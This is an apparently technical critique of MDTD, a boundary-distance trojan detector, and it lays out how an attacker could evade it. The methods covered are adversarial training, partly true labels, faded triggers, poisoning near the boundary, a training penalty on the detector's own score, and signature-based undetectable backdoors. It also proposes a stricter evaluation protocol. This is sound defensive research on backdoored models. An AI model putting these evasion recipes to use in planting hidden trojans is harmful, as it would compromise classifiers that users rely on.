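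### The accuracy cost at the usual noise level

Researchers most often train CIFAR10 models with ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The MDTD tests use 2.55/255 and 25.5/255, which are about a third of the usual value and about three times it. Rajabi and colleagues report no result at 8/255, although their step size of 0.00784, or 2/255, is a common choice for training at that ε.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured the loss of clean accuracy by comparing 186 published adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 98 CIFAR10 models trained to resist noise of 8/255 averaged 87.49% clean accuracy, 7.59 percentage points below ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. The gaps ranged from 0.11 to 15.76 points. The ten most robust models averaged 93.65% clean accuracy.

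These are among the best models specialists have produced, and some used extra training data, so an attacker might not match their accuracy. But their average accuracy is higher than the 82.57% of the MDTD paper's own CIFAR10 model without a trojan. A user who would accept that model has no reason to reject an adversarially trained one with 87% accuracy.

Methods that need less compute lose more accuracy. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for four fast methods on a WideResNet, the network family used in the MDTD tests on CIFAR10. Clean accuracy was 89% to 91% at 2/255 and 86% to 88% at 4/255. At 8/255, three of the methods gave 75% to 80%. Bunzel lists 96% for an ordinary network of this design, so those three lost 16 to 21 points.

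The fourth method, which trains on FGSM noise, kept 84.89% accuracy at 8/255, but a stronger attack changed the model's answer on every image. This failure is known as catastrophic overfitting. An attacker who trained a model this way would not move the boundary much, so clean images would still be close to it, but the model would usually resist FGSM, the one-step attack used in its training. A user who measured distances with FGSM could therefore overestimate them for clean images and set the threshold too high.

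The loss also depends on the task. For CIFAR100 at 8/255, Bunzel found an average loss of 17.47 points, or 13.96 counting only models whose architectures matched exactly. For a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the loss was 8.52 points at 4/255.

### Whether a user would reject the model

Rajabi and colleagues first reply that a user would see the low accuracy, suspect the model and discard it. This is convincing for a ten-class model with 27% accuracy, but not at ε = 0.01, where a user would see little difference between a model with 80% accuracy and one with 81%.

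In between, whether the lost accuracy raises suspicion depends on what accuracy the user expects. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models seldom give the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so a reader who sees 84% can't tell whether robustness lowered accuracy by two points or ten. An MDTD user can't make the comparison either, because they lack the resources to train a trojan-free model. The attacker could also truthfully advertise the model as adversarially trained, and the missing points would look like a side effect of a security feature.

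The user also can't rely on a fixed accuracy cut-off. Rajabi and colleagues call a model with less than 50% accuracy unfit for use, but all six of their trojaned Flower102 models, which they trained without trying to evade the detector, scored between 44.71% and 48.14%. A suitable cut-off depends on the number of classes, since 48% accuracy may be respectable for 102 kinds of flower but is terrible for ten kinds of object.

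### Whether the trigger survives

Adversarial training might also weaken the trojan itself, because a trigger can work only if the distances of the clean image and its trojaned version from the boundary add up to no more than the size of the trigger. If a clean image is more than 0.031 from the boundary in L-infinity, no trigger that changes each pixel value by 0.031 or less can work on it. A picture blended in at 10% strength changes each value by at most 0.1, so moving a clean image to a distance of 0.05 would leave its trojaned version no farther from the boundary than the clean one, and moving it beyond 0.1 would disable the trigger. An opaque patch can change a pixel value by as much as 1, so an attacker can move clean images much farther without disabling it.

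Experiments show a similar difference. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether adversarial training on poisoned CIFAR10 data would remove the trojan. With a "Hello Kitty" picture blended over the image, training with perturbations of up to 4/255 cut the attack success rate from 98.47% to 4.56% and clean accuracy from 94.50% to 87.17%. With a small checkerboard patch, stronger training made the attack more effective up to 12/255, where it succeeded every time and clean accuracy was about 80%. The attack failed only at 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%.

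Gao and colleagues also tried training on images with slightly displaced pixels. This removed the patch trojan, with attack success at 3.03% and accuracy at 84.21%. The method is useful to a defender who trains the model, but an attacker who trains it can avoid using the method.

In the study by Gao and colleagues, the attacker only poisons the data, and the noise is added to every training image, including the poisoned ones. In the MDTD setting, the attacker chooses the noise and keeps it off the trojaned images. This difference probably helps explain why the MDTD attacker's blended picture still succeeded on 86.88% of images at ε = 0.1, over six times the noise level at which it failed for Gao and colleagues, although the two teams' triggers and networks also differ.

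A subtle trigger can also survive adversarial training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes Grond, a trojan whose trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training made three CIFAR10 networks much more resistant to ordinary attacks but did not reduce Grond's success rate. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several earlier studies as suggesting that models hardened against some adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to trojans.

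An attacker with a patch trigger could therefore probably train at 8/255, keep the trojan and lose 8 to 20 points of accuracy. How well MDTD would work on the resulting model is unknown.

### Graphs and speech under adversarial training

On AIDS, a dataset of molecule graphs, adversarial training did little to help the attacker evade detection. The detector's F1 score was 0.91 without adversarial training, 0.96 with noise of 0.01 and 0.89 with noise of 0.1. The model's accuracy was 83% at the lower noise level and 47.77% at the higher one. Rajabi and colleagues describe these results as similar to those for images, but here the attacker severely reduced the model's accuracy without evading the detector.

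The speech results, which appear only in an appendix, are the clearest exception to their conclusion. With noise of just 0.001, F1 for the trigger that replaces a stretch of the recording fell from 0.80 to 0.69. Accuracy went from 94.43% to 94.65% and attack success from 99.95% to 99.75%, so the attacker lost almost nothing. If the false positive rate stayed at 22.4%, the true positive rate fell from about 82% to 62%. For the blended noise trigger, F1 hardly changed (0.81 and 0.82), while attack success fell from 99.93% to 94.97%.

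Rajabi and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker does better on speech than on images. They suggest that recordings vary so much in length and range of values that a little noise barely affects accuracy. If so, the attacker could presumably use more noise, but Rajabi and colleagues didn't test higher levels.

### Giving some trojaned inputs their true label

The other strategy lowers the model's confidence on trojaned inputs and leaves clean inputs unchanged. The attacker labels a share p of the trojaned training images correctly, so a bird image with the trigger is sometimes labeled "frog" and sometimes "bird". Rajabi and colleagues tested shares of 0.5 and 0.7 on CIFAR10, again with IFGSM. The last two columns give clean accuracy, attack success and F1, as before.

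| Trigger | F1 at p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 0.77 | 80.14 / 71.03 / 0.16 | 80.03 / 57.95 / 0.12 |
| Blended picture | 0.91 | 80.08 / 75.42 / 0.80 | 79.82 / 65.45 / 0.82 |
| Coffee mug | 0.92 | 79.27 / 81.01 / 0.88 | 80.43 / 58.28 / 0.92 |
| Coloured square | 0.93 | 80.48 / 78.48 / 0.89 | 75.75 / 55.45 / 0.91 |
| Watermark | 0.91 | 79.61 / 78.21 / 0.93 | 79.61 / 58.40 / 0.91 |
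| Near-invisible | 0.91 | 78.61 / 84.63 / 0.69 | 79.84 / 57.67 / 0.64 |

The paper states that increasing p affects F1 only marginally, while attack success drops enough to make the attack impractical. The effect on F1 is indeed small between p = 0.5 and p = 0.7, but the comparison with p = 0 is more important. F1 for the white square falls from 0.77 at p = 0 to 0.16. Unless the false positive rate was extraordinarily high, a score of 0.16 means the detector caught only about 9% of trojaned images, compared with 70.9% at p = 0.

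The attacker wants images that receive the target class and also get past the detector. With the ordinary white square, at most 29 in 100 trojaned images do both, because the detector stops 71. At p = 0.5, 71 in 100 receive the target class and the detector stops about nine, so at least 62 do both. The attack therefore succeeds more than twice as often on the defended model than with the ordinary square, although it succeeds less often on the undefended one. For the near-invisible trigger, the number of images that do both rises from at most five to at least 27 in 100, if the false positive rate stayed the same.

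A 62% success rate may be enough for an attacker. If they can show a camera three different pictures, each with an independent chance of success at that rate, at least one will succeed about 95% of the time.

The attacker's strategy failed for the coffee mug, the coloured square and the watermark, where the detector's F1 stayed at 0.88 or higher. The white square was also the trigger that IFGSM detected least often on CIFAR10, which is consistent with the model having learned it less firmly. But the attacker chooses the trigger, so a detector that fails on one of six triggers offers little protection.

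### Why success falls at one half

A classifier trained with the usual loss tries to match the frequency of the labels it sees. If a share p of trojaned birds have the label "bird" and the rest have the label "frog", the ideal prediction for a new trojaned bird is "frog" with probability 1 − p. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack*, derive a more general formula. If a is the probability that the original image belongs to the target class, the expected probability of the target class after adding the trigger is

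a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

For an image that looks nothing like the target class, a is zero and the result is 1 − p. Above p = 0.5, the true class is the more likely answer, so an ideal model would predict it instead of the attacker's target. The drop in success at 0.5 and 0.7 therefore results from the shares that Rajabi and colleagues chose and is not a general consequence of evading the detector.

When p is below one half, the target class still wins, but its logit leads that of the true class by only ln((1 − p)/p). Suppose again that a trigger with an L2 size of 1.74 reverses a lead of 5 for the true class, and that the lead changes at a constant rate as the trigger is added. The last column gives the distance from the triggered input to the boundary along the path where the trigger fades out. The distance to the nearest point on the boundary is at most this large.

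| Share p with true label | Probability of target class | Lead of target class | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly 1 | 12 (assumed) | 1.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If clean images had a mean distance of 0.6, a share of 0.1 would be enough to hide the trojaned images among them, and in this ideal model the attack would still always work. Moving the trojaned images all the way to the boundary is unnecessary and could expose them, because MDTD's two-sided rule can also flag very small distances.

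Real networks don't follow this calculation closely. At p = 0.7 an ideal model would almost never predict the target class, yet the attacks succeeded on 55% to 65% of images. The trojaned images should have been on the boundary at p = 0.5, but the detector still caught most of them for five of the six triggers. One likely reason is that a large network can memorise the label of each training image instead of learning the overall frequency. It may then give a confident answer to every new trojaned image, sometimes the target class and sometimes the true one.

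The coffee mug result at p = 0.7 is especially odd. An F1 of 0.92 requires a true positive rate of at least 85%, but only 58% of trojaned images received the target class. Either the detector flagged many images where the trigger had failed, or Rajabi and colleagues measured detection only on images where it had worked, without saying so.

An attacker who controls the training can discourage memorisation by labelling every trojaned image as, say, 60% frog and 40% bird. *LSP Framework* (2024) uses such labels to defeat defences that try to reconstruct the trigger. Models usually classify trojaned inputs with far more confidence than the attack needs, so the attacker can lower that confidence and still succeed often. Rajabi and colleagues instead assigned whole labels at random, a technique designed for attackers who can only poison the data, although their attacker fully controls the training.

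### Evidence from below one half

Rajabi and colleagues took the technique from *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022), which did test smaller shares. Qi and colleagues poisoned CIFAR10 with 150 images that had a blended trigger and the target label, then added between 0 and 450 images with the trigger and their true label. They tried to find the 150 mislabelled images with SPECTRE, a filter that looks for unusual clusters in a network's internal features. The first column gives their image counts as shares.

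| Share with true label | Attack success | Mislabelled images that SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.0% | 67.3% |
| 25% | 86.5% | 45.3% |
| 40% | 83.9% | 37.1% |
| 50% | 76.5% | 6.9% |
| 67% | 65.6% | 0% |
| 75% | 56.5% | 0% |

At a share of 40%, the attacker's success rate falls by only five points, and SPECTRE removes about half as many images as before. SPECTRE filters training sets and doesn't measure boundary distance, so we can't use these figures to predict how well MDTD would work. But they show that the attacker loses the least success in the part of the range that Rajabi and colleagues left out.

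Peng and colleagues also work in this range. They train a clean model to estimate how much each image already resembles the target class. They then set each image's chance of relabelling so that the target class should end up only slightly ahead, with a probability of at most 0.6. An image with no resemblance to the target class is relabelled 60% of the time (p = 0.4). If the clean model already gives the target class a probability of 0.5, the chance of relabelling is 20%. They report success rates comparable to or higher than ordinary attacks on several image datasets, and better evasion of STRIP.

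They do find that a single trigger of this kind may be too weak, so they plant several and use more than one at once. With k triggers, the expected probability of the target class for an image that does not resemble it is

1 − pᵏ

For p = 0.4, the model's confidence in the attacker's target class is 0.6 with one trigger, 0.84 with two and 0.94 with three. Even at p = 0.6, where a single trigger should fail, two give 0.64. The attacker can therefore control the model's confidence on each input by choosing how many triggers to add.

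### Stronger triggers at the moment of attack

Rajabi and colleagues describe using only the label mixing from the method of Qi and colleagues, which also weakens the triggers used in training, for example by making the trigger picture fainter and removing half of its pieces. The attack then uses the full trigger, which is strong enough to overcome the correctly labelled examples. For the blended trigger at p = 0.5, the attack succeeded 76.5% of the time with weakened training triggers and 52.1% without them.

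The effect is greater with patches. Qi and colleagues trained a model with four faint patches, one per poisoned image, and gave two thirds of those images their true label. Attacks using two of the patches at full strength succeeded 97.5% of the time, and clean accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% for a model without a trojan. In the MDTD tests, a similar share of true labels reduced success to between 55% and 65%. An attack can therefore still be practical with a large share of true labels.

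However, a stronger trigger probably also pushes the trojaned image farther from the boundary, where MDTD could find it. Tests with STRIP suggest such a trade-off. At a false positive rate of 10%, Qi and colleagues varied the patches they used in the attack:

| Patches used in the attack | Attack success | STRIP detection | Successful and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at full strength | 97.5% | 99.0% | at most 1% |
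| One at full strength, one faint | 86.5% | 70.0% | 16.5% to 30% |
| Two partly transparent | 59.7% | 35.0% | 24.7% to 59.7% |
| One at full strength | 25.6% | 5.3% | 20.3% to 25.6% |

The last column is derived from the other two, which don't show whether the detected images are the ones on which the attack succeeded. The strongest trigger is nearly useless against STRIP, but an intermediate one gets at least a quarter of the trojaned images through on the same model, without retraining. The same adjustment might work against MDTD, though the best trigger strength could differ because STRIP measures stability under blending.

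### Poisoning images near the boundary

Attackers can also choose which images to poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who trains a clean model and, instead of poisoning images at random, poisons those to which the model gives nearly equal probabilities for the true class and the target class. He and colleagues noticed that randomly chosen images tend to come from the middle of their class and end up far from the target class's clean images in the trojaned model's internal features. Images from the edge of their class blend in better.

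This could plausibly reduce boundary distance too. Suppose the true class leads by 5 on a typical image and by 1 on an image near the boundary, and the attacker wants the target class to lead by 3. The trigger has to shift the difference between the two classes by 8 on the typical image but by only 4 on the other. A model that learns only the smaller shift puts fewer trojaned images deep inside the target class's region.

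The drawback is that the attacker later wants the trigger to work on typical images, where a shift of 4 leaves the true class ahead by 1 and the attack fails. He and colleagues designed the method mainly to make poisoned training images harder to spot, and they measured distances between internal features rather than changes to the pixels.

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Eminence in Shadow* that few training examples lie in the gap between two classes, so relabelling a handful there moves the boundary a long way without affecting most clean inputs. Their attack, Eminence, exploits this to succeed at least 90% of the time while poisoning no more than 0.01% of the training data, or five images in 50,000. It lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.5%.

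Trojaned inputs from Feng and colleagues' attack aren't necessarily near the boundary. The attack optimises the trigger to pull an image's internal features towards the centre of the target class, which could make the model's answer more stable. But it also caps the change to each pixel, and the input's L-infinity distance from the boundary can't exceed that cap. These effects work in opposite directions, and only a measurement could show which is stronger.

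These two attacks, like the methods of Qi and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues, don't require control of the training process. A weaker attacker than the one Rajabi and colleagues assume could therefore use any of the four.

### Whether recalibration helps

Rajabi and colleagues' second reply is that the user can recalibrate on the new model. They conclude that MDTD would then work as before, no matter how often the attacker retrains. They cite their earlier results as support, but report no test comparing detection before and after recalibration on an adaptively trained model.

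Recalibration can correct the false positive rate, but it can't restore a gap between clean and trojaned distances that the attacker has closed. Suppose clean distances are normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.3, and trojaned distances are normal with mean 1.3 and the same standard deviation. A one-sided threshold of 1.09 gives 5% false positives and catches 75% of trojaned inputs. Adversarial training then moves the clean mean to 0.9 and leaves the trojaned distances unchanged.

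| Situation | Threshold | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attacker adapts | 1.09 | 5% | 75% |
| Afterwards, with the old threshold | 1.09 | 26% | 75% |
| Afterwards, with a new threshold | 1.39 | 5% | 38% |

If the user changes the threshold to bring false alarms back down to 5%, the detector misses almost two thirds of the trojaned inputs. The old threshold would catch more of them, but it would also flag a quarter of all clean inputs.

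Recalibration helps even less against label mixing, which changes the distances of trojaned inputs but may not change those of clean inputs. The user would then measure about the same clean distances and set about the same threshold.

Most users set their first threshold on the model the attacker delivered, so they need to recalibrate only if the attacker later replaces that model.

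## Designing a stronger test, and the theoretical limits of detection

Rajabi and colleagues tested MDTD against only two ways of evading it, so a convincing claim of robustness needs a harder test. A similar detector for adversarial examples looked fairly robust in its inventors' own adaptive test, then caught nothing when other researchers attacked it. Several trojan detectors have also failed, some against attackers who made no attempt to evade them. Known theorems show that no single detector can catch every conceivable trojan, but they don't rule out catching particular kinds of trojaned input.

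### A boundary test that failed

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu et al., 2019) presents a detector for images altered to fool a trojan-free model. It is based on the observation that random noise rarely changes the model's answer on a natural image, while a gradient-based attack changes it within a few steps. An altered image just across a decision boundary tends to change class under random noise. The attacker can prevent this by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, but a gradient-based attack then needs more steps to move it out of that class.

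The detector therefore raised an alarm if noise changed the model's probabilities too much, or if a gradient attack needed too many steps to change the class. MDTD similarly raises an alarm when an input is too far from the decision boundary, but it uses distance instead of the number of steps.

Yu and colleagues tested the detector against an attacker who knew the method and minimised a sum of four terms. One term made the model misclassify the image, one made the answer stable under noise, and two kept other classes within a single gradient step. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the detector still caught 49% of altered images in the worst of six settings, at a false positive rate of 20%. On CIFAR10, it caught 37% in the worst case.

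Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced both detection rates to zero. The model misclassified every altered CIFAR10 image and over 99% of the ImageNet ones. Their attack was simpler than the original. From an image x, they computed an altered image x′ that the model misclassified with high confidence, then searched the line between the two:

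x_α = (1 − α) · x + α · x′

If a mixture withstood noise but was too many steps from a boundary, they moved it towards x. If it was too close to a boundary to withstand noise, they moved it towards x′. Some images needed an α below 0.0001, which a coarse search would have missed.

The original attacker had a much harder problem, because four competing terms are difficult to minimise together. The detector's step count was also a poor measure of distance. The detector's code left out the sign operation, so the length of each step depended on the size of the gradient. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient shrinks as confidence grows, so the step count partly measured confidence. Tramèr and colleagues noticed the fault because the published results showed success rates of 8.5% and 32% for two loss functions that normally perform almost equally well.

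MDTD avoids this fault by measuring the size of the noise, but an attacker could still defeat it by searching for a suitable trigger strength. Suppose a trigger has an L2 size of 1.74 and the predicted class changes at an L2 distance of 0.51 along it. At 47% strength, the trigger's size is about 0.82. The trojaned image is then about 0.3 past the change, so its boundary distance is at most about 0.3. An attacker who can tune the trigger for each image could also compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation, so the trojan would give them little advantage. The greater danger is an attacker who trains the model so that one fixed trigger has the same effect on every image.

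### How other trojan detectors have fared

Some detectors fail before anyone tries to evade them. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, examined three that judge whole models. One of them, Neural Cleanse, reconstructs the smallest trigger that forces each class and flags the model if one trigger is unusually small. It uses an anomaly index:

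|smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × median deviation from the median)

Neural Cleanse flags a model as trojaned when its anomaly index is above 2. With only two classes, the median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both deviate from it equally and the index is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. Neural Cleanse can therefore never flag a two-class model. It also failed in seven of eight combinations of large network and dataset. In two of those seven, it flagged clean models as well as trojaned ones.

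*TrojanZoo* (2020) compares eight trojan attacks and fourteen defences, including STRIP, which blends each input with other images. At a false positive rate of 5%, STRIP caught 99% of trojaned inputs from an attack that optimises the trigger and the model together, but only 7% from the simple BadNets attack. Each figure comes from 100 pairs of inputs, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The optimised trigger dominates the blended images, which makes it easy for STRIP to detect. A defence that works against a sophisticated attack therefore may not work against a simple one.

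The same comparison includes an attacker who adapts to STRIP. Blending fades the trigger, and STRIP relies on the faded trigger still working. The attacker therefore retrains the model to classify images with a faded trigger correctly, while the full trigger keeps its effect. With a trigger of six by six pixels, STRIP's true positive rate fell by more than 85 percentage points.

Mo and colleagues tested several detectors against Qi and colleagues' blended-picture and patch attacks, which combine true labels with weakened training triggers. The table gives true positive rates in per cent, calculated from the published precision and F1 scores. False positive rates ranged from about 4% to 8%.

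| Detector | CIFAR10, blended | CIFAR10, patches | Traffic signs, blended | Traffic signs, patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 4.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 3.7 |
| TeCo | 50 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| TED | 57 | 70 | 96 | 44 |
| TED-LaST | 93 | 91 | 97 | 99.9 |

The two stability tests, STRIP and TeCo, mostly did no better than raising alarms at random, while TED-LaST did very well. Mo and colleagues also tried harder attacks in which one trigger leads to different target classes. But none of their attackers trained a model to evade TED-LaST's score, so Tramèr and colleagues would count these results as a sanity check.

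Attackers can also make a trigger depend on something else in the picture. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, trained models in which a white square worked only if the picture also had an unrelated feature, such as rain over a traffic sign or a smile on a face. They labelled pictures with both the square and the feature as the target class, and gave pictures with the square alone their true label. On traffic signs in the rain, STRIP missed at least 99.5% of trojaned inputs at a false positive rate of 5%. On faces it missed 63% to 67%.

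Nobody appears to have measured boundary distance for such a trigger, though the size of the square still limits it.

Ma and colleagues also showed that an attacker may be able to evade detection by accepting a slightly lower attack success rate. MM-BD, a detector for whole models, caught seven of their first ten trojaned models. The three it missed had slightly lower attack success rates, around 92%. The team then trained ten more models with attack success held to about 90%, and MM-BD caught none of them.

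### Letting the attacker aim at the detector

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, although the inventors of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. They warn against reusing attacks from earlier papers, because anyone can build a weak defence that stops a particular attack. The attacker should work against the detector's own score. For a boundary-distance detector with threshold τ, that could mean training the model to minimise

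L_clean + L_trojan + β · max(0, d(x + t) − τ)

The first two terms preserve clean accuracy and attack success. The last term, with weight β, penalises a trojaned input x + t whose distance from the decision boundary exceeds the threshold. During training, the attacker can approximate this distance as the margin divided by the norm of the margin's gradient.

This loss may be hard to minimise, especially since τ shifts as the model changes, so an evaluator should also try something simpler. The faded triggers that defeated STRIP are a good candidate. Suppose the attacker trains the model to give x + s · t its true class, where s is a strength below 1, and to give x + t the target class. If the model learns both, taking away the remaining part of the trigger changes the class, so

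d(x + t) ≤ (1 − s) · ‖t‖

For a trigger with an L2 size of 1.74 and s = 0.7, a trojaned input's distance from the decision boundary is at most 0.52. If clean inputs have a mean distance of 0.6, the trojaned inputs would not stand out. These labels are consistent, unlike the mixed labels that Rajabi and colleagues tried, because the faded and full triggers are different patterns. A sticker in changing light might not stay above the required strength, so the attack suits digital triggers better than physical ones.

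The limit applies to the true distance, which a detector that uses FGSM may overestimate. The attacker therefore has to check the detector's readings. The evaluator should then measure the same inputs with a stronger adversarial attack. If the trojaned inputs have ordinary distances under FGSM but unusually large ones under the stronger attack, the attacker has exploited an error in the FGSM estimate, and the user can replace the estimator. If the distances are ordinary under both, the attacker has probably moved the boundary, and a better estimator will not help.

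An evaluator also needs a reason to stop strengthening an attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one detector with 100 gradient steps per target class, then tried 200 steps and ten random restarts. Accuracy fell by only one more percentage point, which they used as part of their argument that a much stronger attack was unlikely.

### A test protocol

The test should include models without trojans, because users do not know whether their model has one. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) observe that almost all evaluations use only trojaned models and omit the false positive rate on clean ones.

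Very small triggers belong in the test too. In *TrojanZoo*, a single-pixel BadNets trigger succeeded 95.1% of the time. In a colour image, such a trigger has an L2 size of at most √3 (about 1.73), so an input it successfully trojans can be no farther than that from the decision boundary.

A compact protocol could run as follows:

1. Train at least five clean and five trojaned models for each dataset, with accuracy close to the best published. Include a two-class task and a deep network.
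2. Start with fixed triggers: a patch, a faint picture, a single pixel and a trigger that works only on some inputs. Then let the attacker optimise the trigger, and after that the trigger and the model together, the order that *TrojanZoo* recommends.
3. For each model, set the threshold by ranking 1,000 unseen clean inputs, with target false positive rates of 1% and 5%.
4. Run the adaptive attacks: faded triggers, mixed labels, adversarial training and the penalty on the detector's own distance. Increase each from zero in small steps until the attack or the clean accuracy collapses, and also vary the trigger's strength at the moment of attack.
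5. Choose the attacker's best settings on one set of images, then measure the results on another 1,000 clean and 1,000 trojaned images.
6. Measure every distance again with a combination of gradient attacks and with a label-only attack, and keep the smallest value.

For every setting, the evaluator reports clean accuracy, attack success, and the true and false positive rates, all from the same model. The most important figure is the share of trojaned inputs that the model assigns to the target class and the detector fails to flag. This share cannot be calculated from the attack success and true positive rates alone, because the inputs that evade the detector may be the ones on which the trigger failed.

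| Quantity | Result that counts against the detector |
|---|---|
| Trojaned inputs that succeed without an alarm | More than 10%, with clean accuracy less than three points below a trojan-free model |
| False positive rate, overall and for each predicted class | Clearly above the target |
| Smallest distance from all the estimators | Trojaned inputs no farther out than clean ones |
| Alarms that result from failed searches | Most of the alarms on trojaned inputs |

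The limits of 10% and three points are judgement calls, and a user protecting a locked door might insist on 1%. With 1,000 trojaned inputs, a measured share of 10% is accurate to within about two points. MDTD would already fail with the white square when half the trojaned training images keep their true labels.

### Trojans that nobody can find in the model

Even a perfect score on this protocol would show only that a detector catches the attacks tested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some trojans are impossible to find by examining the model. Their best-known construction uses a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

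The attacker adds a signature check to a finished classifier. Part of the input serves as the message and another part as the signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A user who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to notice any difference.

A user who could read the program might spot the check, so Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction for certain models that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training, and the user cannot find the trojan even with the weights and the training data. The proof covers only specific training methods of this kind, not deep networks in general.

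A signature trigger would put trojaned inputs close to a decision boundary, the reverse of MDTD's premise. Suppose the attacker hides a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 values in a small colour image. Writing the signature changes the image by at most √512/255, or 0.089, in L2, so the trojaned image is no farther than that from a boundary. It is usually much closer, because changing one bit, a change of only 0.004, makes the signature invalid, so an alarm for unusually large distances would never go off.

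However, the theorem concerns a user who has the model but no trojaned input. A deployed detector does receive the attacker's inputs, which contain valid signatures. The user could randomize the lowest bit of every pixel value and see whether the prediction changes. A clean image would nearly always keep its class, whereas a signed one would lose the class the attacker chose. An alarm for unusually small distances could work for the same reason. The attacker might respond with an error-correcting code, so that the signature survives some damage, but the theorem does not guarantee that trojaned inputs will escape detection.

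An attacker who can only poison the training data cannot add a signature check to the program, and a network is unlikely to learn one from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes trojans planted by poisoning from cryptographic ones. It also cites *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025), which discusses removing a trojan without detecting it.

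### Why no detector can catch every trojan

Pichler and colleagues reach a different limit without cryptography. They treat detection as a choice between two hypotheses. Without a trojan, every training example comes from a clean distribution P₀. With a trojan, each example has some fixed probability of coming from the attacker's distribution P_b instead. The detector receives the trained model and some extra clean examples, then decides which hypothesis is true. Its error is the average of its false positive and false negative rates, so random guessing gives 0.5.

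The question is whether one fixed rule can keep the error below α for every pair of distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. To make the task easier, the detector is given the training data and a complete description of P₀.

If the number of possible examples is infinite, no rule guarantees an error below 0.5. If it is a finite number |X|, the training set must contain at least roughly

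√(β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)))

examples. For CIFAR10, with 256³⁰⁷² possible images, an error of 10% and β = 0.001, this exceeds 10³⁶⁹⁷. The real training set has 50,000 images.

The square root also appears in the birthday problem, and a small example shows why. Suppose clean examples are equally likely to be any of a million items, while the attacker draws only from a secret list of 1,000. The two distributions hardly overlap. But without the list, items from both look random until they start to repeat. With 1,000 items, a repeat becomes likely after about 40 draws, which is also the number the formula gives for an error of 10%.

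The result extends to judging single inputs. Let r be the smaller of the probability that the model and input are both clean and the probability that both are trojaned. With infinitely many possible examples, no rule can guarantee an error below r. If one input in 1,000 is trojaned, r is at most 0.001, which is also the error of a detector that never raises an alarm. If the user knows that the model is trojaned, r is zero and this limit no longer applies.

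These theorems cover every possible distribution, including pictures made of random pixels, and they do not require the attacker's trigger to work. Real photographs are much more regular, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can succeed in specific settings. They conclude that a detector has to rely on some assumption about the attacker or the data. MDTD relies on the assumption that triggers move inputs away from the boundary. Experiments, not these theorems, are needed to find out whether a practical attacker can break that assumption.

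In their worked example, the detector measures two-dimensional data along one fixed line and checks whether the distribution looks normal. The attacker knows the line and shifts the poisoned points to move the trained classifier's boundary without changing the distribution along the line. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the detector's test gave a p-value of 0.24, far too high to raise an alarm.

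### Whether combining detectors helps

Using two detectors that measure different things could make such an attack harder, because the attacker would have to evade both, but it would also cause more false alarms. If each detector flags 5% of clean inputs and either can raise the alarm, the combined false alarm rate can reach 10%. The user could keep it to 5% by setting each detector to flag 2.5% of clean inputs, but each would then miss more trojaned inputs. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the attacker then needs to evade only one.

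In *TROJANZOO*, an earlier version of the same comparison, Pang, Zhang and colleagues report an encouraging case in which evading STRIP made a model more conspicuous to another defence, ABS. The attacker had retrained the model with faded triggers to evade STRIP. ABS looks for neurons that can force a class and reconstructs triggers from them. Before the retraining, it found a trojan only in the attacker's target class, but afterwards it flagged all ten classes. However, the attacker had not tried to evade ABS. The final version of the comparison lists combined defences as a subject for future research.

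The detector by Yu and colleagues shows why such conflicts should be interpreted cautiously. On ImageNet, their adaptive attack reduced detection to 6.6% for the noise test alone and 20.5% for the number of steps to a chosen class, but no lower than 49% for the combination. They took this as evidence that beating one test meant failing the other. Tramèr and colleagues then found images that passed both, so the apparent conflict came largely from the earlier attack's weak search.

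A boundary-distance detector would pair well with a detector that tracks internal features, such as TED-LaST, or with a single scan of the whole model, which adds no false alarms on individual inputs. The evaluator would then have to train the attacker's model against both detectors at once. Pairing MDTD with STRIP would probably add much less, since training with faded triggers should weaken both.
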